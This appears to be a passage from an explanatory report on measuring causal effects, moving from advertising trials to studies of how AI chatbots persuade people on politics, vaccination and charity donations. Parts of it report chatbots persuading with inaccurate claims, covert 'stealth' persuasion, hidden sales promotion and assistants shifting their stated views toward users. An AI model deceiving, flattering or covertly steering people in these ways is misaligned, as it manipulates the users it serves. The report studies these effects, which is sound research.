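eBay's case does not show whether better statistics could have corrected the error. Facebook has provided the best test of that, because it runs randomised trials for advertisers and also holds detailed records about its users. When a campaign wins the automated auction to appear in front of someone in the control group, Facebook displays the runner-up's advertisement instead. Researchers can set the control group aside, estimate the effect from the remaining records, and compare their answer with the trial's.

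Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, compared non-randomised estimates with the results of randomised trials for 15 American Facebook campaigns from 2015. The people who saw a campaign differed from those who did not, because they may have spent more time online and because Facebook's software directed advertisements towards people it predicted would buy. The researchers used several methods to adjust for many user characteristics. In half of the campaigns, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three whichever method they used. Most of the errors were overestimates, but some were substantial underestimates.

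The records may have lacked one important variable, so Gordon and colleagues calculated how informative a missing variable would have to be to remove the error. For some campaigns, it would have needed more explanatory power than all the variables they already had.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and over 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including interests, past purchases and Facebook's predictions of who would buy. It used double machine learning, the method that Amazon's researchers applied to customer actions, and an older method called matching, which compares people who had similar predicted chances of seeing the advertisement.

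The table gives the median lift across experiments. Lift is how much more often people who saw a campaign took a given action than they would have without it. A lift of 100% means the campaign doubled the number who did so.

| Step | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
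| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A lift of 5% corresponds to a causal share of 5/105, so the typical campaign caused slightly under 5% of the purchases by people who saw it. The estimated share would be about 19% with double machine learning and 39% with matching.

In roughly four fifths of cases, adjusting with double machine learning came closer to the trial's result than a raw comparison of people who had and had not seen the campaign, and in more than half of them it removed at least half of the error. However, its estimate still differed significantly from the trial's about three quarters of the time. An advertiser without a trial could not tell which group its own campaign fell into.

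Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies more in the data than in the models. Who sees an advertisement depends on the state of each auction at that moment, including the rival bids. Platforms rarely keep those details, and even thousands of facts about a user do not make up for the missing auction data.

### Why the errors vary

Naive figures were too high in most of these cases, but by very different amounts, partly because the same confounding exaggerates small effects by a larger factor than large ones. Suppose that people who see an advertisement would buy 1.5 times as often as other people even without it. If the advertisement raises their purchases by 5%, they will buy 1.5 × 1.05 = 1.575 times as often, and a raw comparison will show a lift of 57.5%, more than eleven times the true effect. If it doubles their purchases, they will buy three times as often, and the raw lift of 200%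 will be only twice the true effect. The larger error for small effects is a problem for measuring persuasion, because a single message usually changes few people's minds.

In the 2022 study, Gordon and colleagues also found smaller errors for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before. Errors were also smaller when few people would have bought without the campaign, and when many people in the target group had not seen it and could serve as a comparison. Shoppers who ask an AI assistant about a product have already shown an interest in it, so they probably resemble the audience for which adjustment worked less well.

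Non-experimental estimates sometimes agree with those of randomised trials. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, cites a comparison of medical studies from 1985 to 1998 in which observational results were neither consistently larger than those of randomised trials nor qualitatively different from them. This may be because medical records, unlike a platform's records, often include the main reasons someone received the treatment.

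Researchers also cannot correct a naive figure by applying a standard discount, because the error varies from case to case. The causal share was at most about 25% for Amazon's links but at least a third for the fashion retailer's, and adjustment made some Facebook campaigns look less effective than they were. Records without a trial may be more useful for comparing groups of users. *Observational Data for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Application to Recommender Systems* (Lada, Peysakhovich and colleagues, 2019) shows that, under some assumptions, confounded estimates can still rank users correctly by how strongly they respond. A company could use such a ranking to decide who should see a recommendation first, but it would still need a trial or a natural experiment to measure how many purchases the recommendation caused.

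## What the causal effect of a conversation means

An advertiser that runs a trial on Facebook knows what it has tested, because everyone in the treatment group could see the same campaign. Conversations with an AI assistant differ from user to user, since each reply depends on what the user has typed. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, argue that "the effect of a conversation" can therefore mean several things. A researcher can randomly assign the AI's instructions, but the user and the AI then write the conversation together. The experiment measures the effect of the instructions, and estimating the effect of the conversation that followed requires further assumptions.

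In the paper's main example, a researcher tests whether incivility lowers people's trust in democratic institutions by randomly assigning them to discuss politics with a civil chatbot or a rude one. A therapist and an internet troll are both assigned the rude chatbot. The therapist soon gets it to respond calmly, while the troll insults it and the argument escalates. Both were in the rude group, but only the troll had a hostile conversation.

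### The effect of assignment

Suppose the researcher assigns 1,000 people to each chatbot, and half of each group are calm, like the therapist, and half are combative, like the troll. The table uses invented figures to show how their conversations go and how much they trust democratic institutions afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Civil chatbot | Rude chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 500 calm people | Civil conversation, trust 60 | Civil conversation, trust 60 |
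| 500 combative people | Civil conversation, trust 40 | Hostile conversation, trust 30 |
| Average trust | 50 | 45 |

The effect of assignment, called the intent-to-treat effect (ITT), is 45 − 50 = −5 points. Estimating it requires little more than random assignment and the assumption that nobody's answers depend on which chatbot someone else got. The estimate can still be biased if people drop out unevenly across groups, which is a particular risk with chatbots because chatting takes effort. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 1,297 parents whose children had not been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, or who were unsure whether their children had. About 81% of the parents assigned to a chatbot answered the main question afterwards, compared with 90%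 of those who received no message.

Users help determine which conversations turn hostile, so comparing hostile conversations with civil ones is confounded even when the assistants are randomly assigned. Within the rude group, the gap in trust between the two kinds of conversation is 30 points, but 20 of those points existed beforehand because combative people already trusted institutions less. The comparison would be valid only if people ended up in one conversation or another as if by chance, an assumption that Fresh and Shin call conversation ignorability and that is hardly ever plausible.

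Assignment can instead serve as an instrument for hostility. The rude chatbot made half the conversations hostile, so the Wald ratio is −5/0.5 = −10 points, which is the true effect on combative people. This is a local average treatment effect (LATE), and we can't infer from it how a hostile conversation would affect the therapist.

The exclusion restriction is hard to satisfy here, because a rude chatbot changes more than the hostility of the conversation. If its first insult lowered the calm people's trust by 4 points before they made the conversation civil again, the ITT would be −7 and the ratio −14, although the effect of a hostile conversation would still be −10. Monotonicity would fail if the chatbot's rudeness made some people more polite.

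### Opening messages and policies

The researcher could give both chatbots the same instructions and change only the first line, for example to a greeting or an insult. Randomising that line identifies its effect, meaning that a large enough experiment would reveal it. The effect includes whatever the line sets off later. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) similarly tested a disclosure that a chatbot was trying to persuade people. The server that ran the chatbot received no information about which participants had seen the disclosure, so the chatbot could not adapt to it. Its replies could still differ between the groups if people who had read the disclosure wrote different things, but that difference is part of the disclosure's effect.

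Users normally speak first, so the assistant's first reply depends on what they ask. Even randomly assigned users would therefore not receive comparable first replies unless the researcher also controlled those replies.

Fresh and Shin call whatever determines the AI's replies its policy, including its instructions, its training and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the wording is. The effect of a policy is the effect of deploying one system rather than another, and of these quantities it is probably the closest to what a company or a regulator has to decide. Measuring it requires random assignment and a policy that stays the same throughout the study and doesn't depend on other people's conversations. The policy would not meet these conditions if the chatbot learned from earlier conversations which arguments worked on people who distrust elections and then used them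 on later participants, or if the company updated the model halfway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version to prevent such updates.

A policy effect is an average over very different conversations. The effect of −5 points in the example averages no effect on calm people and −10 points on combative ones. Rudeness itself may not have caused the effect, since a chatbot told to be rude may also offer fewer facts or end the discussion sooner.

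### A single later message

Suppose that a user and the chatbot have been discussing postal voting for several turns, and the chatbot's next reply could be polite or sneering. The effect of that one reply is

τ = E[Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′)]

where H is the history of the conversation so far, a and a′ are the two possible replies, Y is the user's trust afterwards, and E stands for the average. To estimate it from conversations that have already taken place, a researcher needs sequential ignorability. This is the assumption that, among people with the same history, nothing that affects their later trust also affects which reply they get.

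Fresh and Shin expect this assumption to fail. They argue that a user's temperament shapes the history and that a transcript may not fully capture that temperament, so people who received a sneer may differ from those who did not even if their transcripts match. This is a serious problem with human speakers, who respond to things that a transcript leaves out, but the argument seems too pessimistic for AI. In Fresh and Shin's own model, the probabilities of the AI's replies depend only on the history, so the chatbot would be equally likely to sneer at the therapist and the troll if they had produced identical text. The assumption therefore holds if the researcher has everything that the AI had, and the randomness in the replies could even serve as a source of variation.

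It fails when the researcher has less information than the assistant had. The assistant might use a stored profile of the user or memories of earlier chats that are missing from the researcher's data. The data might mix several versions of the model, or the researcher might replace the transcript with a rough summary such as "fairly hostile so far".

Positivity, the harder requirement, means that each reply must have some chance of following each conversation history, but a polite chatbot may never give a dismissive reply to a polite user. Even where both replies are possible, hardly any two transcripts are the same after a few turns, so there are almost no users with the same history to compare. The same words can also be different treatments depending on what came before. "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" may sound sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic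 after a series of dismissive replies.

The most direct remedy is to randomise within the conversation. At a chosen turn, the researcher's software picks at random between a polite reply and a sneering one. The result applies only to the points at which the software intervenes. To get enough similar cases, the researcher can group conversations by how civil they have been up to that turn and estimate an effect for each group. The average effect across all conversations then depends on the share in each group. If a sneer lowers trust by 12 points in friendly conversations and has no effect in hostile ones, the average effect is −9 points when three quarters of the conversations are friendly and −3 when a quarter are. Researchers can also restrict both sides to a fixed menu of replies, so that the same histories recur, but this makes the exchange less like a conversation.

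Replaying old chats can't show how different replies would have affected the user. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) altered an assistant's earlier replies in recorded conversations and left the user's messages unchanged. This can show how the assistant's later replies would change, but a real user would have responded to the altered replies.

### Features and cumulative exposure

Researchers are usually interested in incivility in general rather than one particular sneer, but a sneering reply may also be shorter, more emotional and less informative than a polite one. If rudeness lowers trust by 6 points and the missing facts lower it by 4, comparing the two replies gives a difference of 10 points. Fresh and Shin call this bundling. Randomising whole replies doesn't solve it, because users who get the rude reply also get fewer facts. The comparison isolates the effect of rudeness only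 if every other feature that affects trust is unrelated to rudeness, or if the researcher can account for those features.

Real conversations involve both bundling and confounding by users. Sehgal and colleagues found that parents were less inclined to vaccinate after chats with more personalised, empathetic exchanges, but warn against concluding that empathy backfired, because the parents' own messages shaped what the chatbot wrote. A chatbot may express more empathy to parents who voice more worries.

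Some newer methods are designed to separate the effects of a text's different features. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) considers using generative AI to add or remove a single attribute of a text. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has a language model write biographies of political candidates and uses the model's internal representation of each biography to adjust for its other features. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2026) extends this to features that change from sentence to sentence. These methods could help separate the effects of features bundled together in the AI's messages, but they do not randomize what the user says.

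Cumulative exposure is the total amount of a feature that a person meets, such as the number of rude replies. Estimating its effect involves all of these problems, and people also influence their own exposure, because a user who enjoys a fight will stay for more of it. The best solution is to assign the amount, or dose. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this for relationship-seeking, a style in which the model uses humour, simulates emotion and talks about itself. They made five versions of an open model by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity at different strengths, which users find harder to override than written instructions. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the style became stronger in even steps and that the replies stayed coherent.

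The researchers then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions for four weeks of short weekday conversations. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People's sadness at the end of conversations grew, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A one-session experiment would have overestimated the lasting appeal and missed the growing attachment. The trial still measures a combined effect, because humour and simulated emotion increased together.

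### How conversations differ from recommendations

The methods Sharma and colleagues used on Amazon depend on features of recommendation links that conversations mostly lack. When a rush of visitors arrived at a product's page, they all saw largely the same row of links next to the product, whereas a rush of users to an AI assistant would produce thousands of different conversations.

The outcome is also harder to observe than a click, which a website logs automatically. Researchers have to ask people what they believe. Some won't answer, and others may guess the purpose of the study and say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Sehgal and colleagues left about a week between the first survey and the chat to reduce this problem. Researchers can also count actions, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) did with petitions and donations, but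 many changes of mind never lead to an action they can count.

On Amazon, direct visits to a product's page showed how many people wanted it without a recommendation. Such visits could partly serve the same purpose for a shopping assistant, because customers can also reach a product's page without it. There is no obvious equivalent for political opinions. More web searches about postal voting might show growing interest in the subject, but not which side people were coming to favour.

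The user also chooses the topic of a conversation and steers it. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' political messages in the chats it examined. An experiment in which a chatbot argues about an assigned issue therefore tests something most political users don't ask for. Even covert attempts at influence depend on the user raising a suitable subject, as in the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

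If a user and an assistant agree at the end of a chat, the assistant may be the one that changed its position, because assistants also adapt to their users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that every assistant it tested moved towards the user's stated preference on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, though they were more restrained about politics. But according to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the political views it inferred from a user's custom instructions and memory.

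Finally, people click on a recommendation within moments and on the same website, whereas a conversation may affect a vote or a clinic visit weeks later. In the HPV trial, neither the chatbots nor the government's materials increased the number of parents who reported a vaccination within 45 days. Sehgal and colleagues note that 45 days may be too short, because vaccination requires an appointment. A longer study would give people more time to act, but also more time to talk to friends, read the news and use other assistants, all of which add noise.

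### What the conversation is compared with

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes that researchers name the counterfactual whenever they state a result. This matters because the same conversation can have a large effect compared with one alternative and none compared with another.

Sehgal and colleagues assigned parents to receive no message, a government text about the vaccine, or a conversation with a chatbot instructed to encourage vaccination. Compared with no message, the chatbot in its usual style raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.48 standard deviations (SD), and the government text raised it by 0.53 SD. After 45 days, only the text had a detectable effect (0.17 SD). The comparison with no message is the right one for parents who would otherwise hear nothing about the vaccine. A health agency that already has a good leaflet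 needs to know whether a chatbot would do better, and this trial provides no evidence that it would.

For people who use an assistant to look something up, the realistic alternative is often a web search. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in Britain researched two of four political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Their other two topics served as a comparison. Research helped people judge true and false statements more accurately, with an estimated effect of 0.26 in the study's statistical model. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13.

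Opinions followed the same pattern. Doing research moved people towards progressive views by 0.23, and the difference between chatbots and search was again 0.02. Using the chatbots therefore changed political opinions, but no more than using a search engine did. Someone who wants to know what happens as people switch from search to chatbots needs the comparison between the two.

Studies of learning support the same conclusion. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found that people using ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, but about as much as people using Google. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between a chatbot and a search engine in what people learned about debated topics, though with only 194 participants the study could have missed a moderate difference. Luettgau and colleagues point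 out that most search engines now offer AI summaries, so a comparison with ordinary search may no longer show what people would believe without AI.

Comparing a conversation with fixed text can show how much the conversation adds to the effect of the arguments alone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with one model were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and conversations with another were 52% more persuasive. On those figures, reading a short message would have produced roughly 70% of a conversation's effect. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that a chatbot was more persuasive than a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. But in a study by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, Californian voters answered in-depth questions about ballot measures better with a chatbot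 that drew on the official voter guide than with a traditional digital guide.

The effect of chatting is also different from the effect of the AI's instructions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 22% of participants chose a sponsored book when it appeared in search results, 27% when a chatbot presented it without a sales pitch, and 61% when the chatbot actively promoted it. Moving from search to chat added about 4 percentage points, and the instruction to persuade added another 34. A retailer deciding whether to offer a chatbot needs the first figure, while a regulator deciding whether to restrict hidden promotion needs the second.

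To isolate the effect of an assistant's instructions, researchers often use the same assistant without them as a neutral comparison. This subtracts any influence the ordinary assistant has, though it may not be neutral. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected ratings from 7,434 people and found that liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every tested model except Grok. If an ordinary assistant moved people 3 points to the left and a modified one moved them 5, the measured effect would be only 2 points.

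Someone choosing between products would naturally compare an assistant with another company's, but the result depends on which company. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) asked six companies' models to write about 107 political issues. OpenAI's model mostly gave neutral or ambivalent responses on 77 of them, while Grok mostly supported the proposition on 50. The propositions pointed in different political directions, so supporting them is not the same as leaning left or right. Still, a third assistant could look influential compared with one of these models but not the other.

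## Survey experiments on AI persuasion

Much of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, such as that the minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour, then chat with an AI instructed to argue for one side, and then answer the same question again. The researcher chooses the topic, and the AI argues openly. Researchers randomly assign participants either to this conversation or to a control group that chats about something neutral, watches an unrelated video or does nothing. The effect is the difference between the groups' final answers.

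Researchers pay the participants, so nearly everyone assigned to a conversation has one. The first stage is close to 100 points, whereas the invitation in the invented shop raised use of the assistant by 20, so the ITT is almost the same as the effect of a conversation. The design therefore estimates the average effect of having an overt conversation among people who take paid surveys. It cannot measure reach, the share of people who would ever have such a conversation. Suppose a conversation moves opinions by 10 points and 3% of voters have one during a campaign. If those voters respond as the participants did, average opinion among all voters will move by 0.3 points.

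### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is probably the largest study of this kind. It collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and one of 19 models then tried to persuade them. On average, the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the statement, the average effect was 15.2 points.

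The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the participant. The table shows how much each change added to the model's persuasiveness.

| Change to the AI | Extra effect (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
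| Reward model, added to open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, added to companies' own models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The first row is predicted from the trend across models. The trend was clear among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, but they found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had trained. The two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were the same size and differed only in post-training, the adjustment of a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. The newer version was more persuasive than even GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger.

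The reward model is a second AI, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the first AI wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. A simpler method, training models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people, did not make them detectably more persuasive.

Giving models personal information about participants did very little to make them more persuasive. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and others also received details such as age, education and party. No version added more than one point, which gives little support to fears that AI will persuade people by tailoring arguments to each of them. Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had also found little benefit from tailoring.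 They found little benefit from interaction either, whereas the larger study found conversations about three points more persuasive than a short text, a difference that is easy to miss without a large sample.

### Facts and accuracy

Of the eight sets of instructions the researchers tested, the most persuasive told the model to present facts and evidence. Telling it to draw out people's views before arguing, or to appeal to their moral values, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims, so this association may partly reflect other things that the instructions changed.

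The researchers used an AI with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share rated accurate was 62% when the model was told to focus on facts and 78% under other instructions. When the researchers combined the most persuasive features, they estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of the claims inaccurate.

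Across conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, so these results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. The researchers also told one model to invent information, which did not make it more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. False claims can still persuade, though. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

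### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Opinions on policy may be easier to change than opinions on politicians, especially during an election campaign. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to chat with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in their national election. Simon (2026) writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements usually do. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

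However, Lin and colleagues took their advertisement figures from earlier experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tried to make the comparison within a single experiment. In August 2025, they assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues. For the first issue, whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower university fees that states charge their residents, participants watched an unrelated video, watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, or chatted with one of four models. The advertisement raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3.

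These percentage points are not comparable with the points in the British experiments, because Chen and colleagues counted how many people ended up on the AI's side, while the British researchers measured how far the average person moved along a scale. If many people start just short of supporting a policy, a small movement along the scale can turn many of them into supporters.

On the second issue, the minimum wage, the chatbots argued against an increase. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from their own earlier study, in which a similar advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points. They reweighted it to match the new participants, which reduced it to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so the reweighting roughly doubled their lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7.

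The earlier study had found no clear difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot and an advertisement. Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models are now more persuasive than advertisements, which is plausible because the two studies were similar in most other ways. However, a typical participant read over 600 words from the chatbot in a seven-turn exchange, while the advertisement lasted a minute at most. Because the experiment compares whole formats, it cannot show whether the AI's arguments were any better.

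In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on another 6,157 people, this time having the models always argue against the participant's existing opinion. The effects ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* measured an effect of 0.36 SD for conversations of this kind, which it used as a comparison for covert influence.

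Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to rely on facts, but contrary to the British findings, it made no difference overall. It appeared to make Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. They also had an AI rate each conversation for its use of sources and numbers, and these ratings were unrelated to how much people's attitudes changed. Attitudes changed much more in conversations where the AI suggested taking action, such as calling their representative. But an AI may suggest this mainly to people it is already persuading, so this could be the same confounding by users that makes hostile and civil conversations hard to compare.

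### Debaters and canvassers

A person who argues back is a tougher benchmark for a chatbot than an advertisement, which cannot answer objections. Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI with human persuaders or human-written messages. The average difference was 0.02 SD in the AI's favour, which is indistinguishable from zero.

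The results behind that average vary widely, and the researchers attribute about three quarters of the variation to real differences among the studies rather than chance. They suggest that the model, the topic and the choice between a conversation and a single message together explain most of the variation, but 12 results are too few to separate these influences reliably. Seven of the 12 results came from single messages, and five of the 12 came from versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Nearly half of the participants came from the earlier study by Chen and colleagues. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average covers models that companies have since replaced.

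Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders. Their four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Software randomly matched each participant with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that chatted about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person.

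The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues. For each group of human persuaders, the table gives the group's effect compared with the neutral chat, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI's lead over the group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
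| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade participants in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

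Next, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to about a debater's speed and message length. It then did no better than the coached debaters. Without these limits, it replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers assigned participants to the limited AI at random, so the restriction caused the drop. They think it did so by reducing the amount of information, because the limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37,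 and the number of claims closely predicted the effect across their conditions. Shorter messages and longer waits may also have mattered. The ratings by Chen and colleagues are another reason to be cautious about this explanation, though they measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the AI made.

The human persuaders also had to work in an unfamiliar way. To keep out AI-generated text, the software stopped them from pasting prepared material, and they could not type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may do better by voice, in person or with friends who already trust them. The experiments therefore show that AI persuades strangers better than skilled people do in typed conversation, where speed and length matter a lot.

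### Donations to charity

People can change their answer on an opinion scale without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues used real money in their fourth experiment. They gave 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about an unrelated topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

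Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The latest version of the paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, up from nearly three times in the June 2026 version.

The difference between the AI and the canvassers, 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1), is more reliable than the ratio. The ratio depends on how much people would have given without any appeal, and only 341 participants had the unrelated chat used to estimate that. The interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference stays at 14.7 pence, the ratio is about 11 at the low end of that interval and just over 2 at the high end.

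Most of the AI's 14.7 pence lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, so even if all of those extra donors had given the full pound, they would account for only 6 pence of the lead.

The result is important because an effect on opinions does not guarantee an effect on actions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that the two effects could be unrelated and that conversations full of information were less effective at producing action. But giving away a pound just received from a researcher is easier than making a monthly payment from a bank account.

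### How the effects fade

Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so their results cannot show how long the change lasted. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports a follow-up with some participants a month later, when 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, following up five to ten months after the conversations. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments, just over two thirds of the total, rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over them was down to 1.5 points.

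Based on these figures, most of the effect seems to disappear quickly and the rest more slowly. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, about 1% would be left after five months, but about 14% of the AI's effect remained. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. The original plan also didn't include the long follow-up, so the researchers had more freedom in how to analyse it.

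The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, when participants received another £1 and decided again how much to give. Those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. This may not matter to a charity, which has already received the money. Similarly, a conversation the day before an election could change a vote even if the voter's opinion later reverted, whereas one held six months earlier would probably change very little. Experiments with single conversations can't show whether repeated ones would sustain the effect or add to it.

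### Guessing the purpose of the study

Participants who answer the same question before and after a persuasive chat can often guess what the researchers are testing. If they change their answer to be agreeable, the measured effect will be too large, and if they repeat their first answer to seem consistent, it will be too small.

Hackenburg and colleagues reply that politeness or careless answers cannot easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points that remained reflect a real change in belief, but a weaker one for the 11 points that disappeared, because people may have forgotten the arguments or may never have changed their minds. A researcher could test for politeness directly by telling some participants to expect a large effect and others to expect none, then comparing their answers.

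Politeness is less likely to distort the comparison between AI and human persuaders. Both groups of participants answered the same questions, and neither knew for certain whether they had talked to a person or an AI, so politeness could explain the AI's lead only if people were more polite after talking to the AI. Donations are also harder to explain by politeness, since being agreeable cost participants money.

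### People who drop out

An AI will look more persuasive than it is if people who dislike being argued with leave before the final question. In the 2025 British experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after learning which group they were in, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between groups. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results hardly changed.

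Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5% of participants. In two of their experiments, fewer people left the AI conversations than the human ones. They calculated Lee bounds by removing the surplus participants from the group that kept more people, assuming first that those participants were the most persuaded and then that they were the least. The AI was still more persuasive in both cases. Drop-out on this scale is therefore a minor problem compared with the uncertainty about why people changed their answers.

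### Paid attention

The participants had also agreed beforehand to pay attention, and the British experiments of 2025 admitted only people who had passed a short writing test. This does not bias the comparison between groups, but it means the participants were probably more willing than the average voter to read long arguments. Weighting the results to match the British population by age, sex and education made almost no difference, but weighting cannot correct for how interested the participants were in chatting about politics.

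There is some evidence that the conversations held people's interest. Participants in 2025 could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee, yet they stayed for seven exchanges on average, or about nine minutes. In the later experiments, a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that conversations this long would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

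Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. But he reports that Chen and colleagues' earlier study, which included the cost of reaching people, put AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, AI would save a campaign a useful amount, but far less than its lead over professional persuaders might suggest.

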